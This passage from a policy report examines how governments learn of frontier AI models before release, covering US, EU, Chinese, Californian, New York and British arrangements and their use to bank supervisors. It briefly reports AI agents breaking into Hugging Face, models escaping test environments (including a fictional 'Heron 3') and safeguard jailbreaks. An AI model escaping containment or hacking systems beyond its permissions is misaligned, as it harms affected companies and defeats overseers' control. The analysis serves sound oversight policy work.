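Forlini reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market. Officials therefore obtained both a temporary withdrawal and changes to the models, which is close to what a power to approve them would have provided. But because the directive came after the launch, any bank using Fable 5 to search its own code lost access to it, as did all other users.

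The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this rule fits AI services badly. A customer with an account has only potential access to answers the model has not yet generated, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials rescinded in May 2025.

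### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch a new model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance, and on 26 June it announced that the launch would be limited. OpenAI said in a statement, which the Center for American Progress quotes, that it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning to launch to everyone. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, described the decision as giving in.

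Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the partners. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical consultancy Stratfor, says the federal government vetted them. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it only sent a list. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the model came out the next day.

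The two stages were 13 days apart. Under the order, the government gets its time with a model before the partners receive it. In this case, officials instead extended the period when the partners had the model and the public did not. This is arguably better for defenders, because it gives the partners a longer head start over attackers.

OpenAI gave the government early notice by describing the model to officials before launch. The process also looked much like government approval, although formally OpenAI had agreed to a request. The Center for American Progress argues that the company must have taken note of what had just happened to Anthropic, and that is hard to doubt. Still, OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and Altman's complaint shows only that the company would have preferred to launch widely.

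Google's next release did not cause the same trouble. Forlini reports that on 21 July the company said it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before launch.

### The framework that nobody published

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was complete, again without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

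The next day White House staff went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini calls the document a draft and thought it unclear whether the work was finished, so officials may still have been willing to change it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies will see the details. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when Conner listed who has access to it as an open question.

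Some of the contents have leaked. Nolan reports that a mix of administration officials will run the reviews, with no single agency in charge. That could help the Treasury, which would have less influence if the NSA ran the reviews alone. It could also repeat the confusion of April, when nobody was responsible for passing on the warning.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan takes that limit to cover the developer's own staff. If so, it would reduce the chance of theft or an accident inside the company for up to 30 days. But a developer may use a model internally for longer before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The limit would also be expensive for a company that relies on its best model to write code and do research, so developers would have an incentive to keep the review short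 or not take part.

### Jay Clayton's task force

A second set of arrangements came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: checks on the model itself, an internal team that tests those checks, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Banks organize their own risk controls in much the same way. All four layers report within the company. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its four layers includes telling the government about a model before release.

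On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. According to the Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task Force* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and is supposed to consult operators of critical infrastructure. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also belong to it. The Treasury thus has a place in both arrangements, and again no banking regulator is among the named members.

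Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers already have such a body, which writes rules for its members and can fine them under the SEC's supervision. An AI version could require its members to send early notices without a new law from Congress, but a company that disliked the rule might be able to leave.

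The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as one of three subjects. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) also reports that the group is concentrating on how to use existing law.

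Michael is to build a system through which developers give the government "early warnings" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. These would mostly be incident reports, made after something has gone wrong. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". A jailbreak that a developer discovers in testing could count as early notice if the developer reports it before releasing the model, so the system could easily handle both early notice and incident reports. Adding a planned release date to the form would take almost no effort.

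### The autumn releases

It is unclear whether the most important models of the autumn went through the review. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). This fits the order's plan to give trusted partners access before everyone else, but OpenAI could have chosen a phased release without officials asking for one, as Anthropic did in April. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluations by Britain's AISI, but those took place outside the American scheme.

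GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to SecureBio's dates, OpenAI was sharing the model with at least one outside tester three weeks earlier, so it could have given the NSA a similar period of access. It is not established whether OpenAI did so, or whether Anthropic did so for Claude Fable 5.2. The order does not require a developer or the government to announce a review, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence that a model went unreviewed.

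| Model | Contact with the government before release | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unclear | Export controls from 12 June, lifted by 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI previewed its plans and the model's capabilities | Asked for a limited launch on 26 June; cleared a broad one by 8 July |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google gave access | No known objection |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Unclear |
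| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fable 5.2 | Unclear | Unclear |

In Britain, by contrast, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its cyber tests on 1 December, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They appeared two weeks after the newer model's release, too late to give the public early notice, but a bank can at least read them and see that somebody competent tested the models.

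### Secrecy

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and said that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only the companies know them. Representative Lori Trahan, who has sponsored a bill on the subject, wants a civilian agency to handle the reviews under public scrutiny.

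The government has not explained its decision. It has good reason to keep the NSA's tests secret, and developers need to know that officials will protect their trade secrets. Neither concern applies to the routine parts of the procedure, such as which office a developer should contact, when the 30 days start, and which agencies are told the result. Publishing these details would not help anyone break into a bank. Without them, a supervisor in Ohio or a central bank abroad does not know whether to expect a warning or whom to ask for one.

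Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a released model later turns out to be good at attacking payment systems, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the NSA's test was wrong, the review was too short or the developer never submitted the model. The Federation of American Scientists wants verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith" for much the same reason.

### Advantages for large companies

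Only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework, according to Nolan's source. Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights worry that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Some do not know whether they are allowed to submit a model. A small company exempt from review could lose sales if buyers, especially cautious ones such as banks, treat the review as a mark of quality.

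Early access is also valuable because a company on the list of trusted partners can fix its software and build products before its competitors have seen the model. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical abuses, in which the government favours a developer that the president's family has invested in or gives one political party early access before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened.

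The government can fairly reply that a few large companies make nearly all the models that worry it, so any useful meeting would include the same companies. It can also argue that choosing 50 partners by the damage their failure would cause is better than letting a developer's sales department choose them. But that argument only works if officials choose on those grounds, and nobody can check while the criteria and the list are secret. For financial stability, a payment processor that serves hundreds of small banks deserves a place on the list ahead of most of the better-known companies.

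### Pressure behind a voluntary scheme

Writers on both the left and the right think the scheme is in effect a licensing system, including those at the left-leaning Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on 26 June that the order had really set up involuntary preapproval, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) said it was still uncertain, days before the framework was complete, whether the process was truly voluntary.

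The order could not legally have been compulsory. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the government would have needed a new statute from Congress or an existing one that gave it the power, and the order cites none. The export controls remain an implicit threat. They rest on an existing statute, though it fits badly, and a company challenging them in court would lose money every day its product was off the market.

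There is still little public evidence of a licensing system, only one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, both in June, before the framework existed. The delays lasted 19 and 13 days, much shorter than one would expect from Stratfor's warning about slower American innovation and gains for Chinese rivals. Google's model went through with no known objection. But the public record would not show cases where a company gave in to a threat before officials had to act, or any private requests made since August.

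The government's case for acting in June also deserves some weight. The order commits it to deploying the best and most secure technology rapidly, and officials believed that a model with weak safeguards was already available to the public. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It objects to leaving the power with a government that was at the same time fighting Anthropic in court over the "supply-chain risk" label.

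A developer that fears a directive like the one in June will want to talk to officials early, which makes notice to the financial authorities more likely. But Amazon's report of a jailbreak apparently cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales, so the same developer has reason to say as little as possible about weaknesses in its safeguards. Bank supervisors need to know about those weaknesses. Developers might answer more honestly if officials promised to use a voluntary notice only to prepare defences. The order calls for limits on how the government uses its access to a model, but it leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

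## Reporting duties in law: the European Union, American states and China

The American federal review is voluntary for developers. The European Union, China and California legally require developers to report to a public authority, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote these laws to inform the public, to control what chatbots write or to learn from accidents, and gave little thought to financial stability. Most reports are due on the day of release or after something has gone wrong, and only New York requires developers to send them to a financial regulator.

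### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the earliest notice of any of these laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The notice can arrive months before release, but it only has to show that the model meets the threshold and need not include a release date or test results.

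The EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the act, requires a fuller document later. Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report describing the model, the risks they found, the safeguards, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that signatories, including Anthropic, must finish assessing and reducing these risks two weeks before they put the model on the EU market. But they can wait until release day to send the report, and the code lets a developer acting in good faith send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. During the two weeks before release, the developer therefore has most of the information a central bank would want but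 doesn't have to share it with any authority.

The act has much larger penalties than the American state laws. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CMS, it can impose the 3% fine on a developer that refuses to make a model available for evaluation, so the EU has a legal right of access that the American review lacks. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, although models don't need its approval before launch. It gained the power to fine these developers only on 2 August 2026.

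Neither the notice nor the model report automatically goes to the European Central Bank or to national bank supervisors. Bank supervisors enforce the act's rules on high-risk AI that financial firms use, such as credit scoring. If they can't finish an investigation because they lack information about the underlying model, they can ask the AI Office for it. A supervisor could use this power when investigating a lending tool that may be unfair, but not to learn about a model that hackers might use next month, because there would be no high-risk system to investigate. The AI Office would have to decide to share a warning about such a model, within its duty of confidentiality.

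Incident reports are quicker. Under the code, a developer has two days to tell the AI Office that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, which can include banks and payment systems, though the banks would already know by then.

### China

China's rules come closest to requiring government approval. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion. In practice, regulators test the model before they accept the filing, and the company waits for their acceptance before launching to the public. The government therefore gets notice of the model, access to it and a chance to block its launch. A company that breaks the rules may have to suspend its service and may be fined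 under China's other laws on data and cybersecurity.

The filing is mostly about what a chatbot might write. The company describes its training data, its blocked keywords and its answers to a set of test questions. The technical standard behind the assessment lists 31 risks, including subversive or violent content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It does not list the ability to break into computers, so a model that is very good at attacking banks could still pass easily.

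The People's Bank of China, the central bank, was not among the seven government bodies that issued the measures. It could presumably ask the internet regulator about a model, but the measures don't require anyone to inform the bank. They also exempt models that the public in mainland China can't use, so a Chinese developer that gave a powerful hacking model only to selected companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, might not have to file.

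### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. The full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to state the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

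A developer can therefore comply by posting the report when it launches the model. It can also remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Such redactions are sensible in a public document, but a list of unpatched flaws would be among the first details removed.

Large developers also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Cal OES reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, calls for summaries every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A summary can arrive before a model's release, but the schedule isn't tied to release dates.

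The law defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that it misses much of what worries central banks. To qualify, a single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Even a $2 billion theft from banks might not count if a gang directed the model throughout, because the gang would be overseeing it. A day without payments might not count either, because it could do great harm without destroying anyone's property.

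Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But most types of incident the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and SB 53 did not cover the break-in, an omission that state senator Scott Wiener called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers would probably not have had to report the same break-in at a payment processor either.

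State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government and to "appropriate state agencies". They could therefore share one with the Federal Reserve or California's own bank regulator, but not with a foreign central bank. The clause doesn't mention the summaries of internal-use risk, which only staff with a specific need to know may read. These summaries are the only confidential reports that might arrive before a model's release, and the law doesn't clearly permit officials to share them.

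The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". Under the EU's rules, a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million.

### Carrying out the Californian law

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide by Ziosi and colleagues to implementing SB 53. They describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks it. They think this suits a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. But they find that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They say it also has to decide how detailed a company's published safety framework should be and how to sort the reports it receives.

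How reports are sorted matters a lot for banks. Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into a company that makes accounting software. An emergency planner could easily file this as a minor incident, while a bank supervisor might know that 300 small banks use the software. Someone who knows this needs to see the report, or at least a list of the companies affected.

One of the guide's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. They know the subject well but are not fully independent.

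California may soon go further. The announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) recommends independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. With testing during development, the state would learn of a dangerous model well before its launch, which SB 53 does not reliably ensure. These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess models.

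### New York

New York's RAISE Act is the most promising of these laws for bank supervisors because the state's financial regulator runs it. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), puts the responsible office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and has it report to the department's head. California, by contrast, gave the work to existing agencies (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

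The duties closely follow California's. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model, and large developers must also send the office a summary of risks from internal use every three months. The definition of catastrophic risk is the same and has the same gaps. Incident reports are due much sooner than in California, within 72 hours of when the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened.

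New York's office also has more freedom to share. It may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", taking into account how severe an incident is, whether the risk continues and whether other agencies need to act. It could send a summary to the Federal Reserve the same day, and the law doesn't clearly bar it from sending one to a foreign central bank. It must limit access to the summaries to authorised people, but it works for the same superintendent as the state's bank examiners, so getting a few examiners authorised should not be difficult.

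The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the official statute page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The office, known as DIGIT, opened a portal on 10 November for large developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

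Each large developer has to name three contacts when it registers, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, so New York's financial regulator will know whom to call about a worrying model. Missing or false registration details can cost a company $1,000 a day. If a company fails to publish or send a report, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

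The office can also create new transparency requirements by regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It could try to use this power to require release dates and cyber test results a month before release. A developer might object that the legislature had already set deployment as the deadline for publishing a report. The office would have a better chance if it required a separate confidential notice and left the public report unchanged.

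Some legislators already want a stronger law. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits, more scrutiny of models during development and possible limits on computing power.

Other states are copying the basic design. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same priorities in Michigan and Massachusetts bills. CSIS sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. A supervisor can use these frameworks to judge a company's general practices, but can't learn from them that a particular model is coming in three weeks.

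### Sharing reports between states

If a developer reports a problem to New York, a bank regulator in Ohio may never hear of it. In September 2026, the law and policy site Lawfare published a plan by Narayan that would fill this gap by using a platform financial regulators already have. Narayan is especially concerned about models that companies have not yet released, which can be more advanced than public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards.

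The obvious candidate is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors runs. States use it to license mortgage lenders and money-transfer companies, so state financial regulators already have accounts.

Suppose that in February Larkfield AI, the fictional developer of Heron 3, sends New York its quarterly summary, which mentions that the model escaped a test environment through a flaw in a remote-access product. New York's office decides that other states should know and places the summary on the platform, where only named officials can open it. Ohio's bank regulator reads it the same afternoon and asks the state's small banks whether they use products of that kind. New York has legal authority for its part from January, so no legislature would have to act first.

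Confidentiality is harder to guarantee. The RAISE Act exempts these reports from New York's public records law, but not from the records laws of other states, such as Ohio. Under federal law, confidential material on the NMLS keeps its legal protection when state and federal financial regulators share it. That protection might not cover sharing with California's Office of Emergency Services, which is not a financial regulator. A court might also doubt that Congress meant a law about licensing lenders to cover an AI company's safety reports.

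Sharing would also be voluntary and rather one-sided. New York's office decides case by case what to pass on. California could contribute incident reports, but its law does not clearly provide for sharing the summaries, which are more valuable because they can come before a release. The platform would carry only what developers had already reported, and developers do not have to tell New York a release date in advance. The proposal is still worth trying because it would cost little and reach the supervisors of small banks.

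### What each law requires

| Law | Reports and deadlines | Recipient | Largest penalty | Can a bank supervisor see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold; model report by release | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the AI Office shares them |
| China's Interim Measures | Security assessment and filing before public launch | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | No stated route |
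| California's SB 53 | Transparency report by release; internal-use summary every three months; incidents within 15 days | The public for the first; Office of Emergency Services for the rest | $1 million per violation | Incident reports, if the state passes them on |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | The public for the first; Department of Financial Services for the rest | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes, the office is part of the state's bank regulator |

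### Whether these laws would have given warning of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Two of the four laws did not apply during those six weeks, New York's because it was not in force and China's because Anthropic does not offer its models there.

The Commission might have learned that Mythos existed through the EU's early notice, since Anthropic would have known the model's computing needs well before February. But it is uncertain whether the act applied. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Citing Politico, it adds that the EU was largely left out of discussions about Mythos. Even if Anthropic had given notice on time, it would have reported the model's size but not its hacking ability, and the office receiving the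 notice would have had no duty to tell the European Central Bank.

California's SB 53 came closer to requiring early notice. Anthropic published its system card with the announcement, which would normally satisfy the duty to report by deployment, but some Project Glasswing partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The law counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Partners who searched their own software for flaws were arguably using the model rather than evaluating it, in which case the public report was due in March. Anthropic could reply that it was still trying the model out with a small group, and the law's wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

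An earlier public report would have alerted the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England if someone there was monitoring Anthropic's website, but it would have alerted criminals at the same time.

The confidential summary avoids that problem, but it might not have been due before the announcement. A three-month schedule has a deadline about every 91 days, and 42 days passed between the start of internal use and the announcement. If the deadlines fell at random, the chance of one landing in that window was 42 ÷ 91, or about 46%. The summary would also have needed to cover the new model, and it was required to address only the risk from Anthropic's own use, not the risk from criminals who might get the model later. Even if it had arrived in time, it would have gone to an emergency agency with no clear permission to send it to a bank supervisor.

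So none of these laws would have reliably warned a financial authority before 7 April. If the RAISE Act had been in force, New York's bank regulator would have had roughly an even chance of receiving a summary in time, and could have passed it on to the Federal Reserve. The summary might have contained little about hacking, but it would still have been more than most supervisors got in April.

Anthropic voluntarily briefed more of the government, and did so earlier, than these laws required. But a company could have said nothing until launch day without breaking any of these laws.

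### Proposals in Congress

Early federal drafts would have kept the states' timing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft Great American AI Act with the state laws and finds that the draft requires nearly the same transparency report, due before or at deployment. A national version of that rule would reduce companies' paperwork somewhat, but it would not give banks more time.

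The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which has since changed considerably, would have overridden state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. The sponsor's summary listed the laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would displace. New York's financial regulator could have lost its incident reports before receiving any. The post also criticises the bill for inviting the public to report incidents in confidence without including whistleblower protections. Employees are often the only people outside management who know about a dangerous unreleased model, so a channel that leaves them unprotected will probably produce few early warnings.

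Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the three main proposals as of early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the regulator block dangerous models. All would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how early the government would learn about a model.

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the regulator would learn about a model by evaluating it, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. The amount of warning would depend on when the regulator evaluated the model.

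Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government would know about every covered release in advance. Banks could also use the waiting period to patch their systems. But the Treasury and the banking regulators would know in advance only if the Commerce Department told them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could notice a dangerous model while staff were still testing it, long before the company filed a report. It is the only one of the three that would clearly cover the weeks of internal use before a release. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

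## Britain, other countries and sharing across borders

No British law requires AI developers to warn the government before they release a new model. Instead, developers agree to let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models, and its findings help the Bank of England judge the danger to banks. In September 2026 the US government interrupted this arrangement by asking American developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. It dropped the request in October. Any government that depends on American developers for warnings could lose those warnings in the same way.

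### What AISI gets from developers

The British government set up AISI after the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, and made it part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developers whose unreleased models AISI tests. AISI is a research body, so it can't order developers to hand over a model.

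Working by agreement has some advantages. Developers have let AISI test models with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, and Anthropic gave it a newer version of Mythos Preview soon after the first. A law requiring a report on release day would not have given AISI this access.

But a developer can stop cooperating at any time. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to AISI, the first time it had done so. This broke no British law.

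Giving AISI a model also gives it early notice, because the institute learns that the model exists and can guess roughly when it will be released. But this notice goes to a science ministry, and it helps banks only if someone at AISI sees that a finding matters to them and tells the Bank of England. AISI would probably do so with the developer's consent, since a release date can move share prices.

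### What the Bank of England receives

The fullest public account of the Bank's side is Andrew Bailey's letter of 9 July 2026 to Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. She had written to him two weeks earlier about frontier AI and cybersecurity. Bailey replied that the Bank was fortunate to be able to draw on AISI's guidance and expertise. He cited one AISI result directly, the April evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI has published on its website.

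The letter mentions no list of coming models, no advance warning of releases and no right to see AISI's results before publication. The Bank may receive more than Bailey described, since he kept information about individual banks confidential and would have had good reason to do the same for an unreleased model. But he was answering questions about what the Bank was doing, so he also had reason to mention a standing arrangement for early notice if there was one.

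The Bank seems to have had no useful warning in April. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes Bailey on Tuesday 14 April describing how "you wake up to find" that Anthropic may have cracked open the world of cyber risk. He thought this had happened the previous Friday, 10 April, three days after Anthropic's announcement. He was speaking loosely, and his staff may have known sooner, but his July letter also dates the Bank's focus on the subject from the release of Mythos. AISI may already have had the model by then, so the problem may have been communication between the institute and the Bank.

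The Bank also gets threat intelligence from the National Cyber Security Centre and talks directly to the main AI companies. In May an industry group that the Bank co-chairs with UK Finance brought AISI, the cyber centre, regulators and financial firms together to discuss the new models. Such meetings have some value even without a written procedure, because people who have met can call each other the next time.

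Hillier's committee had also asked who was in charge. Bailey called cyber resilience a shared responsibility of regulators, government and the security authorities. The British Treasury is the lead department for the financial sector's resilience, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise firms, and the cyber centre provides technical help. If AISI found on a Friday evening that an unreleased model could break into payment software, it would have at least four bodies to call. If each assumed that another was handling the warning, the weekend could pass before anybody told a bank. The authorities did issue a joint statement to firms in May, but they had several weeks to write it.

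### The September meeting

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee met on 26 June and again on 25 September. In the 13 weeks between those meetings, developers launched Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely. The committee can hold extra meetings, but its normal timetable is too slow for a warning about one model, so staff would have to handle such warnings.

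Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) describes the record of the September meeting. The committee said that incidents in test environments during the third quarter had reinforced its July view of frontier AI. The incidents showed that increasingly autonomous models could take unexpected actions when their safeguards were weakened.

The committee kept the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks must hold, at 2%. This capital absorbs losses but would do little to restart a payment system that attackers had stopped.

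Politico had reported the American request the day before the committee met. If AISI could not test the newest American models before release, the Bank would also lose its best independent source of information about them.

### Testing before and after release

Bailey has asked mainly for more testing. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) wrote on 23 July that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination around testing frontier models before wider deployment. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reports on an article Bailey published two months later, in which he called rigorous testing "a sensible starting point" and wanted it both before and after deployment. He thought a formal regulatory framework might emerge over time but was the wrong place to begin.

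This is a request for access before release, not for the power to approve releases. Bailey doesn't ask in either of his July letters for a dated notice from developers to central banks, which would be much simpler, and that seems a missed opportunity. A central bank can't run AISI's tests and doesn't need to, but it could do a lot with a release date and a list of the kinds of software at risk.

Bailey wrote that tests should ensure "intervention is both possible and effective". That requires someone with the authority to act on the results. For an American model, the developer or the US government has that authority. The Bank of England can act only on the banks, for example by telling them to patch a product quickly or disconnect it for a few days. Such measures can work, but only if the Bank gets the results early enough to use them.

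The British government is also changing the law on reporting incidents. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, reported in October that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They would tighten the rules under which operators of critical national infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Reports that victims make after an attack may help the next bank to be attacked, but the rules place no duty on the company that made the model.

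### The request to test American models first

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

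The second part of that explanation is hard to check. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluations by AISI, so either the policy had exceptions or it only required AISI to wait until the Americans had finished.

Accounts also differ on how firm the request was. Kelly writes that the White House "asked", while Butcher writes that it ordered companies to stop sharing and that this led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. If Butcher is right, Anthropic had not lost interest in British testing when it bypassed AISI earlier that month. The official's remark about every new model also suggests this. "Asked" fits the legal position better, because the June executive order sets up a voluntary scheme and does not ban sharing with allies.

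A request from the US government was still hard to refuse. A directive like June's, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, would presumably also cover British testers.

| Model | Release | AISI's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected organisations | Had the model by mid-April, perhaps earlier |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | OpenAI's system card lists its evaluations |
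| Mythos 5.1 | By 9 September | Anthropic did not submit the model |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | The White House asked the developers to wait |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Published test results on 1 December |

AISI could still start testing the three models of 22 September on launch day with an ordinary account, as it had done with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But the public safeguards would have been on, so it would have learned less about what an attacker could do after getting round them. Banks also lost any early notice.

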